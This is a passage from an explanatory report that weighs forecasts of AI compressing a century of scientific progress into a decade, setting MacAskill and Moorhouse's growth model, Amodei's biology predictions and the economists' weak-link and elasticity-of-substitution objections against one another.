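The share for thinking alone is probably lower than 70%, because spending on research labour includes the wages of people who do physical work, such as technicians. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also take over some of the work that now counts as non-labour spending. The table shows how many years of progress the equation yields in ten years for three values of the share, with physical inputs held constant. In the top row, only hardware improves.

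| Growth in AI research effort | Thinking only | Thinking 70% | Thinking 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year (hardware alone) | 82 | 47 | 30 |
| Fivefold a year (conservative scenario) | 280 | 170 | 100 |
| 25-fold a year (aggressive scenario) | 660 | 430 | 280 |

With a 50% share of thinking, the conservative scenario only just reaches a century of progress. If algorithms also stopped improving, the speed-up factor would be about three. Over the ranges in the table, the growth of AI effort changes the result eight- or ninefold, and the share of thinking changes it two- to threefold.

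Physical inputs would probably grow too. Once thinking was abundant, companies would have strong reasons to build laboratories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into running experiments under AI direction until robots could take over. If physical inputs grew by 20% a year, thinking would have to grow by about 49% a year, rather than 57%, to sustain the faster pace.

All three columns use a Cobb–Douglas function, which favours the forecast because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking and equipment substitute poorly for each other, scarce equipment caps progress, however much AI is added.

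### Whether additional researchers are less able

Smith argues that research drew in less able people as it expanded, and that extra copies of an AI would not be less able. If both claims are right, the human record may overstate the diminishing returns to adding AI researchers. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) gives the evidence for the decline in human researchers' average ability. Researchers rose from 0.6% of the American labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the most able people were already doing research in 1960, those who joined later would have lowered the average.

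Nobody can observe research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. People who left research had earned about 8% less beforehand than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. The spread of earnings among graduates also widened as more people went to college, as one would expect if colleges were admitting students with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model to these patterns and estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mostly because college education expanded.

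The estimate depends on the assumption that differences in ability explain the whole increase in the spread of earnings. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, the estimate could be too high or too low. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received roughly 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. They caution that differences in experience could explain some of the gap.

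MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from this work that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect may instead be declining ability, and that λ should be closer to 1 for AI. At λ = 1, the initial jump would be tenfold instead of 21.5-fold, and the shortcut would give a total requirement of about 290 instead of 620. At λ = 0.5, near the bottom of the range they consider plausible, the total would be about 2,900.

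But Ekerdt and Wu do not estimate λ, and they distinguish their effect from it. Average ability falls when research takes a larger share of the workforce, whereas duplication depends on the total number of researchers. If a country's population and its number of researchers both doubled, the share would stay the same and average ability would not fall, but more people would be working on the same problems.

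Their finding bears more directly on fishing out. When they account for declining ability, their estimate of how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances falls by nearly half. β drops from 1.72 to 0.93, assuming no duplication and TFP growth of 1.5% a year. A similar proportional reduction in the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use would cut the growth needed to sustain the faster pace from 40% to about 22% a year, and the total requirement from 620-fold to about 150-fold. So the evidence favours a larger speed-up, but for a different reason from the one they give.

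### Fodor's objections and Moorhouse's reply

In a 2025 critique of the argument, the cognitive science researcher James Fodor called the comparison between 25-fold and 4% growth unfair because it credits AI researchers with every improvement in computing but counts human researchers only by number. People also get faster computers and better software each year.

This objection to the "600 times" figure is sound, but it weakens the forecast less, because the equation starts from the progress that human researchers actually made with the tools they had. If better tools made each person 10% more productive every year, AI research effort would still be growing about 24 times as fast as human research effort on a logarithmic scale.

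Fodor also doubted that the trends would last. He pointed out that the growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply together are not independent, because if algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably spend less on hardware. Many technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down. The cost of reading a genome, for example, fell quickly and then more slowly. He saw signs of a slowdown in OpenAI's decision to withdraw its expensive GPT-4.5 model from its service for developers, and in the mixed reception of Meta's Llama 4.

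Moorhouse agreed that nobody can assume the trends will continue. But he replied that the computation used in training had already grown about a hundred-million-fold since the introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone who knew only that would expect growth to continue for a while, and might reasonably spread their guesses about where it would stop over many further tenfold increases. He also thought progress often comes in overlapping bursts, so a new source of gains can take over as an old one fades. In the web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and MacAskill warn that enlarging training runs may already be bringing smaller returns than it used to.

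In the conservative scenario, one trend stops and the others continue at only slightly reduced rates. Fodor's point about dependence matters here because scarce power and disappointing models could slow all the trends at once.

Fodor's other main objection was to the evidence that AI will match human researchers at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely largely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Fodor argued that few researchers have checked whether high scores carry over to real work, that models often fail on altered versions of familiar problems, and that test questions sometimes end up in the training data. He knew of no case in which a language model had significantly accelerated scientific research.

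Moorhouse accepted that benchmark scores do not necessarily translate into useful work. He gave the example of an AI that does tasks taking up 20% of a researcher's time a thousand times faster, but cannot help with the other 80%. The researcher would get at most 25% more done.

Part of this criticism is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues list results that AI systems had produced by late 2026, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and faster methods for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in computing. These are research results, which can be interpreted without a benchmark score. However, they come from mathematics and computer science, where researchers need few physical experiments, so they provide little evidence about the columns of the table in which laboratories matter.

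Moorhouse was also more cautious than he and MacAskill had been in the paper, which called a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not". In his reply he called a significant acceleration after parity, perhaps to ten times the usual rate of growth, "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely". He put the chance of a self-sustaining software feedback loop at perhaps 40%, and thought technology was unlikely to be advancing ten times faster in all areas by 2030.

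## The estimate from what limits research in biology and medicine

Amodei reaches about the same figure as MacAskill and Moorhouse without counting researchers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he asks what slows biology down and how much of that delay a large number of very capable researchers could remove. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he calls his answer a guess.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, more research effort always brings more progress, though with diminishing returns. Amodei expects extra intelligence to stop helping at some point, because adding AI systems doesn't make a laboratory mouse grow faster. His forecast also covers only biology, medicine and neuroscience, while theirs is an average across all fields. Either forecast could therefore be wrong while the other is right, and their agreement on a factor of ten does little to confirm that figure.

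### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as an input in this sense and asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data or social obstacles already limit the speed of progress.

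He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. A cancer cure may have a minimum development time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
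- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow the use of technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

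Amodei thinks all of these except physical laws will loosen over time. AI might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or speed up building a bigger accelerator. Progress would start slowly and accelerate as AI found ways around the obstacles. He doesn't estimate how long the slow start would last. If the first three years ran at the ordinary pace, each of the other seven would have to bring almost fourteen years of progress to make up a century.

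In biology, Amodei expects the main limits to be data, complexity and the speed of experiments, with human constraints added once clinical trials begin. Many biologists doubt that AI can help much because, they argue, it can analyse data but cannot produce better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysis, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement.

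### From one major discovery a year to ten

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from such tools.

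He then argues that more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. Very few people make them, and the same people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck or lengthy searching. Many could have come years earlier. For example, it took 25 years before anyone used CRISPR for gene editing. Many began as small or neglected projects, so money alone cannot explain them. He also believes most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He infers that hundreds remain to be made. At ten times the usual rate, powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

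Making major discoveries ten times faster may not speed up all of biology tenfold. If these discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its ordinary pace, the overall speed-up is 5.5 times, and a decade brings 55 years of progress. A tenfold overall speed-up would require nineteen times as many major discoveries. AI would presumably speed up the other half too, but turning a tool into a treatment takes long practical work. Amodei himself notes that making CRISPR safe for use in people required constant improvement in its accuracy and in reaching particular cell types.

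The evidence about talent also has other explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and stronger students, which make a second discovery more likely. People also remember the neglected ideas that turned out to be right and forget the ones that deserved neglect. Researchers who set out to find the next CRISPR would have to test many ideas of both kinds, and each test would take laboratory time. Amodei mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, who struggled for years to win support from other scientists. That example fits better under his heading of human constraints, because the idea already existed but lacked backing.

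The historical record gives little reason to think that adding researchers multiplies rare discoveries. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the treatment of cancer and heart disease fell as research expanded. Amodei can answer that he means exceptional researchers. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that researchers' average ability fell as research expanded gives that answer some support. The forecast then depends on AI systems resembling the best scientists rather than average ones, which his definition of powerful AI assumes.

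Whether the rate can rise tenfold also depends on why major discoveries are rare. If they are rare because few people look in the right places, more searchers would find more of them. If each one depends on an earlier tool, extra researchers can shorten only the delay between the tool and the discovery. A long backlog of discoveries that are already possible would allow a burst, followed by a slower rate once AI had worked through it. If one major discovery is made in an ordinary year, a century of progress uses up about a hundred, and the "hundreds" in Amodei's estimate would be enough for that.

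*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes a result from September 2026 in which researchers at Anthropic had about 950 AI agents search a huge DNA database. The agents, working mostly on their own, found a system that resembles CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what it does. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for decades before anyone turned it into a gene editor, so the agents have matched the early observation but not yet the invention that followed. Because scientists often recognise the importance of a major discovery only years later, it would also be hard to check the rate of such discoveries as they happen.

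### A thousand years in ten, but not a hundred in one

Amodei is open to the possibility of a thousand years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, though both mean an average hundredfold speed-up. His reason is that experiments and equipment involve a delay that AI cannot remove, and researchers have to repeat the experimental cycle a minimum number of times to learn what they could not have deduced.

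Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes eight months. The work would take at least 40 months, so no amount of AI could finish it within a year. In ten years, though, a laboratory could complete three such projects in succession, and thousands of laboratories could work at the same time. Running more projects in parallel would therefore produce more results over the decade, even though each would still take at least 40 months.

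This reasoning works only if a thousand years of progress does not involve much longer chains of discovery than a hundred years does. If the chains grew in proportion, the two forecasts would be equally hard to meet. A thousand years of progress would also take about a thousand major discoveries, more than the hundreds Amodei believes remain to be made.

Some readers who replied to Amodei on the forum LessWrong thought he was far too cautious. They saw no reason for AI to stop at slightly above the level of the best humans, and doubted that anyone could be confident that the physical obstacles can't be avoided. One suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine, because limits other than intelligence will then hold back research. Neither side offers measurements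 of how much faster a typical experiment could be.

### Slow experiments and poor measurements

Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) is the most detailed reply from someone who writes about biology. It was published by Asimov Press, where he is a founding editor. McCarty shares the hope but thinks many of the obstacles are physical and that more computation will not remove them. He focuses on laboratory work and leaves clinical trials aside.

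Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires researchers to copy pieces of DNA and insert them into cells, which takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. McCarty suggests using organisms that divide faster, such as a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or methods that avoid living cells. These changes would save a day or two per experiment, which is useful but far from a tenfold gain by itself.

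Cost limits how many experiments people can run at once, and Amodei's argument relies on running many. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020. A gene for one human protein still costs several hundred dollars. AI can propose protein designs far faster than laboratories can afford to make and test them. McCarty adds that cost need not hold back progress in the long run, since society would gladly pay to test drugs that AI had shown to be promising.

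His other concern is measurement. Biologists still cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, and hundreds of the bacterium's roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions. When researchers deleted an important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. Most instruments capture a cell at a single moment, which makes it hard to learn how one event in the cell leads to the next. McCarty wants a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but building one requires better data from real cells.

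Automation also has obstacles. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film in a dish without being told to look for it.

Amodei could accept nearly all of this, since he expects AI to invent the better instruments and methods that McCarty asks for. But McCarty thinks biologists have to improve experiments and data before AI can reach its potential in the field. If McCarty is right, the slow start could take up much of the decade.

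### How fast clinical trials could go

Amodei accepts that new drugs will still need human trials. He thinks trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy but largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large studies to show that it does more good than harm.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. A trial of a weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a trial of a drug four times as effective needs 25.

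However well a drug works, researchers have to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they also have to wait that long to see it.

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. He concludes that an effective drug could go through the whole process in about a year, which leaves time for a few attempts within the decade. The approval after nine months was an emergency authorisation, and the first full American approval came in August 2021. The vaccines also had advantages that most drugs lack. The virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated trial participants fell ill within months to show whether the vaccines worked, and governments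 paid for manufacturing before the results were in.

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, is a better guide to what happens under ordinary conditions when a drug works extremely well. McCarty cites a trial of 5,300 women in South Africa and Uganda in which it gave complete protection. Gilead, the manufacturer, began that trial in 2021, and American regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. Even with such a strong result, the last stage of testing and the review took almost four years.

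Demis Hassabis says a drug typically takes about ten years to develop, as Ramesh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. If development took one year, researchers could learn from several failures and still deliver a cure within the decade. If it took four years, they would have time for two attempts. If it took ten, only drugs already in development when the decade began would arrive in time.

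Past development times are therefore evidence against treating Amodei's one-year figure as a general rule. He would reply that most past drugs were weak, and that better laboratory models could weed out failures before human trials. This reply seems most plausible for vaccines against common infections, where the benefit shows quickly. It is much less plausible for preventing Alzheimer's, because researchers have to wait for untreated people to become ill. Amodei acknowledges this problem for anti-ageing drugs, since ageing takes decades, and hopes that researchers could measure reliable biological markers of ageing instead of waiting for the final outcome.

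### Predictions for cancer, infection and lifespan

Amodei mostly extends past trends to estimate what a century of progress might include. He expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, although drug-resistant strains that evolve in hospitals might be an exception. He also expects doctors to prevent Alzheimer's and to cure most genetic disease and most mental illness. He says the list isn't based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

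Amodei predicts that both cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more. He says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would eliminate most cancer within the century even without AI. A steady 2% fall would cut the death rate by 87% in a hundred years, but a 95% cut would take 148 years. The US cancer death rate has fallen 34% since 1991, according to American Cancer Society figures cited in a June 2026 review of Amodei's predictions, which Shimabukuro, the editor of an education journal, wrote with help from ChatGPT. That is a little over 1% a year, and a century at that pace would cut the death rate by roughly 70%. Some of the fall came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research would not repeat. The trend in deaths is also a poor guide to the trend in new cases.

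The lifespan prediction rests on a weaker trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei considers another doubling, to 150, consistent with the past. Much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which can add little more once few children die. He knows that the next doubling would need treatments for ageing itself, but argues in a footnote that smooth trends usually combine very different advances.

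Shimabukuro counters with a 2024 study in *Nature Aging* by S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, which found that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. They judged radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. Amodei's forecast is about compressing what human scientists would have achieved anyway, so if they would not have doubled lifespans by 2100, a tenfold speed-up would not do it either. Amodei also concedes that nobody could confirm a doubling within ten years, because people would not yet have lived long enough.

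### What Amodei and Anthropic have said since

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei repeated the lifespan prediction and named the physical world and human bureaucracy as the main obstacles, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In September 2026, he said that curing most diseases within five to ten years sounded hard but remained possible. He said this would require people to apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, the Chinese outlet Jiemian News reported in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026).

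On 10 November 2026 he dropped most of the caution. In a video for investors before Anthropic's sale of shares, Ramesh reports, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. The timing is similar to that in his October 2024 essay, where he wrote that an aggressive timeline would bring his list of advances in seven to twelve years, between 2031 and 2036. But in the essay he predicted only the end of *most* cancer, cures for *most* mental illness and better treatment for heart disease.

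Doctors and drug executives objected within days. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors considered the timeline impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) notes that the virologist Angela Rasmussen responded with a mock promise to test for every disease from one drop of blood. She was alluding to Theranos, whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, went to prison for fraud. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, added that cancer is many diseases and would take more than a decade to eradicate.

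Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, gave the most specific evidence in response to a similar claim, that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. According to Ramesh, Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. This is a serious objection to the view that existing tools are enough. It is weaker against the 2024 forecast, which assumed AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does. The objection about trials applies to both, since even a perfect drug candidate has to be tested in people.

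Anthropic's own drug research is at an early stage. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The company said it would need to improve Claude further to realise AI's potential in medicine. Ramesh reports that most of the work has not reached human testing. If these drugs take the ten years that Hassabis calls typical, the first will reach patients in about 2036, when Amodei's decade ends.

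## The view that the slowest steps will limit the speed-up

The objection that clinical trials would hold up AI-designed cures is one case of an argument economists make about research in general. Research has many steps, and if AI greatly speeds up some of them, the others will take up nearly all the time and money. Speeding up the fast steps further will then hardly help. These economists mostly accept that AI could speed up science, but they expect a gain well below tenfold, or one that takes decades to arrive.

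### A partly automated working week

The simplest version of the argument is Moorhouse's example of the researcher who gets only 25% more done when AI does a fifth of the work a thousand times faster. Computer engineers call the rule behind it Amdahl's law. When a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI accelerates a share p of the work, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), even if AI is infinitely fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to accelerate more than 90% of the work. The required share is about 91% if AI does its part a hundred times faster, and almost 95% if it does it twenty times faster.

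The share of research that AI could accelerate depends on how researchers spend their time. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. It judged that abstract reasoning alone, including writing and coding, would be enough for six of them. If all 14 took equal time, an AI that did those six instantly would make the scientist 1.75 times as productive.

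But Epoch AI put planning and directing studies among the other eight tasks. AI that met the forecast's condition could do anything a researcher can do remotely, including that planning and directing. People would be left with physical tasks, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. So the argument against this forecast is mostly about laboratories and equipment.

### Thinking and equipment as separate inputs

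Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to equipment, laboratories use about σ% more thinking for each unit of equipment. The Cobb–Douglas function that MacAskill and Moorhouse use has an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, just as extra taxi drivers are useless without extra taxis.

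With MacAskill and Moorhouse's split of 70% thinking (C) and 30% physical inputs (P), the general formula for research effort is

R = (0.7 × C^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.3 × P^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here C and P are multiples of their present amounts. When σ is below one, the exponent on C is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. If physical inputs stay as they are, research effort approaches a ceiling:

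(1 ÷ 0.3)^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with p = 70%. Ten times as much thinking then raises research effort 2.7-fold, and unlimited thinking raises it only 3.3-fold. After the usual adjustment for duplicated work, the pace of progress rises about 2.5-fold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same kind of ceiling to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* This report applies it to research, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the calculation. The table assumes unlimited thinking from the first day and no growth in equipment for ten years.

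| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on research effort | Speed-up at the start | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold | 1.5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 2.5 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 17-fold | 8 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 120-fold | 37 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 51,000-fold | 3,400 | 230 |

The speed-up fades during the decade because ideas become harder to find. The 620-fold increase in effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse's shortcut requires is possible only if the elasticity exceeds about 0.84. Small errors in estimating the elasticity matter a great deal in this range, since a value of 0.7 would imply about 40 years of progress and a value of 0.9 more than two centuries.

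### Weak links in research and in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper. They built on the economist William Baumol's 1960s observation that sectors with slow productivity growth can hold back a whole economy. Growth may be limited, they wrote, by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, illustrate this with an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI made writing a hundred times faster and did nothing for construction, the economy might only double, because people would still need buildings. They see the same problem in a laboratory where AI summarises papers but people still have to pipette fluids.

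Charles Jones, of Stanford University, calls the slowest steps weak links. The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. His favourite example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. That explanation fits past computers better than the AI in the forecast, which could also choose hypotheses.

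He adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up its dangers, since an attacker needs to damage only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do great harm to banks or a virology laboratory.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much weak links have mattered since 1950. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after that year, but had kept improving the machines they used, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines at the same tasks soon stops helping, and most growth comes from giving machines new tasks. The figure rests on ChatGPT's judgments of how far firms had automated each of a long list of tasks in each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. It also depends on their assumed elasticity between tasks of 0.3, and the lost growth falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1.

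Jones and Tonetti find that, with the same elasticity, output would rise by only 18% if AI became infinitely productive at a third of the economy, roughly the share of income that goes to knowledge workers. This is a one-off gain, holding everything else fixed. In the long run, AI also helps to automate further tasks, so they simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

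In the second future, weak links delay the acceleration but don't prevent it, and growth reaches rates like those in a century-in-a-decade scenario some years after 2040. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, however, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to research budgets in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to address Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, making all of them infinitely productive at their present tasks would raise the pace of progress 2.25-fold. If AI can do only half of those tasks, and the rest still need telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, the pace would rise 1.44-fold.

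AI makes a much larger difference when it takes over human tasks. In Jones's model, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of what human researchers do could raise the pace up to fourfold, and AI that took over 90% could raise it up to 225-fold. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over about half. This is well below the 90% required under Amdahl's law because Jones assumes that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. He concludes that Amodei's millions of AI geniuses would not bring a tenfold acceleration if computers could do less than half of human research tasks.

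He also thinks people dismiss smaller speed-ups too easily. If AI raised TFP growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's after 150 years, compared with roughly 15 times at the old rate.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Nobody has a good estimate of how well thinking replaces physical inputs across science. Benjamin Jones relies on Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, which compared the citations teams received with their members' citation records. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), a team's impact is typically near the harmonic average of its members' scores, which gives more weight to low scores. If two researchers score 10 and 90, their ordinary average is 50, but their harmonic average is 18.

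For the median field, this corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5. But the team members were all people, and presumably most of them contributed thinking. Although the result shows that a brilliant colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one, it provides little evidence about whether brilliant colleagues can make up for a shortage of equipment such as microscopes.

Other estimates of the elasticity of substitution come from outside science. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 study by Young that found 0.4 to 0.5. These values would imply a speed-up of between about two and eight times if they applied to thinking and laboratory equipment. They may not apply, since the relationship between a factory worker and a machine tool differs from that between a biologist and a sequencer.

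In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate for AI research itself, where the main physical input is computing power for experiments. Their basic model suggests that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. But when they allow for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, which means extra thinking is nearly useless without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

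Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by estimating how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research. They roughly calculate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has recently raised that productivity by about 9%, and that a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%. They find signs that the 9% figure is rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

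MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption of an elasticity of one is therefore more favourable than most of the available estimates. But those estimates mostly describe how firms using existing methods respond to modest price changes. Over a decade, researchers could invent methods that need less equipment. Jones and Tonetti similarly note that in their model, once firms can automate more tasks, machines replace labour more easily than the elasticity between tasks suggests.

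### From inventions to growth

Epoch AI doubts that research matters as much to growth as the forecast implies. According to official American estimates, private research accounted for about 0.2 of the 0.8 percentage points of yearly TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes about another 0.2 points to publicly funded research. Research therefore accounts for half of TFP growth, but only a fifth of the growth in output per hour of work. Much of the rest comes from investment in machines and buildings, better management and learning on the job.

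In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, all growth in total factor productivity (TFP) comes from research. If only half does, making research ten times faster while the rest stays the same raises TFP growth 5.5-fold. Epoch AI concedes that the official figures may miss some of the benefits that one company's research brings to others.

Epoch AI still expects AI to speed up economic growth greatly, perhaps tenfold or more, mainly by doing ordinary work. American employers spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating labour in general creates more value. Epoch AI argues that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. The larger economy could then pay for the infrastructure that experiments need. On this view, a rapid acceleration of science would come after years of very visible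 disruption to employment.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on what happens after invention. They argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that even very capable AI would spread only as fast as people, firms and governments could change their habits and rules, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. As Genewein and colleagues describe this view, AI's effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and they would come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

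Ramani and Wang give some historical support for this, citing Comin and Mestieri's finding that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes during the twentieth century. Poor countries often had access to an invention long before most of their people used it. Ramani and Wang also point to knowledge that nobody has written down. A person with a good kitchen and a detailed recipe may still cook badly without practice, and AI might have to learn many trades by doing them. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* likewise predicts that if AI scientists produced a great many new ideas, there would be barriers to putting them into practice.

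Slow diffusion is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation because TFP rises only when firms put inventions to use. A decade could produce a century's worth of working prototypes and leave TFP almost unchanged. Slow diffusion does not refute a forecast that is only about inventions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that competition would overcome resistance. If one country waived the permits that delay new factories, it could soon have most of the world's industry, and others would face strong economic and military pressure to do the same. This argument seems more convincing for factories and weapons than for schools or hospitals, where a country can fall behind for decades without becoming vulnerable to military defeat.

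### Ways around the slow steps

The share of research that AI cannot do may shrink. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks left to people to become bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate them too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in the weak-links models, but every improvement in technology shrinks the share that only people can do.

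Much of the disagreement is about how fast that share shrinks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to the weight that economists give to weak links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak, agrees with much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and so predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

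MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to make existing laboratories more productive. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and designing the best ones. AI could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If the elasticity were 0.5 and thinking were unlimited, laboratories would have to become about six and a half times as productive for progress to be ten times as fast, and even more productive to sustain that pace as ideas became harder to find.

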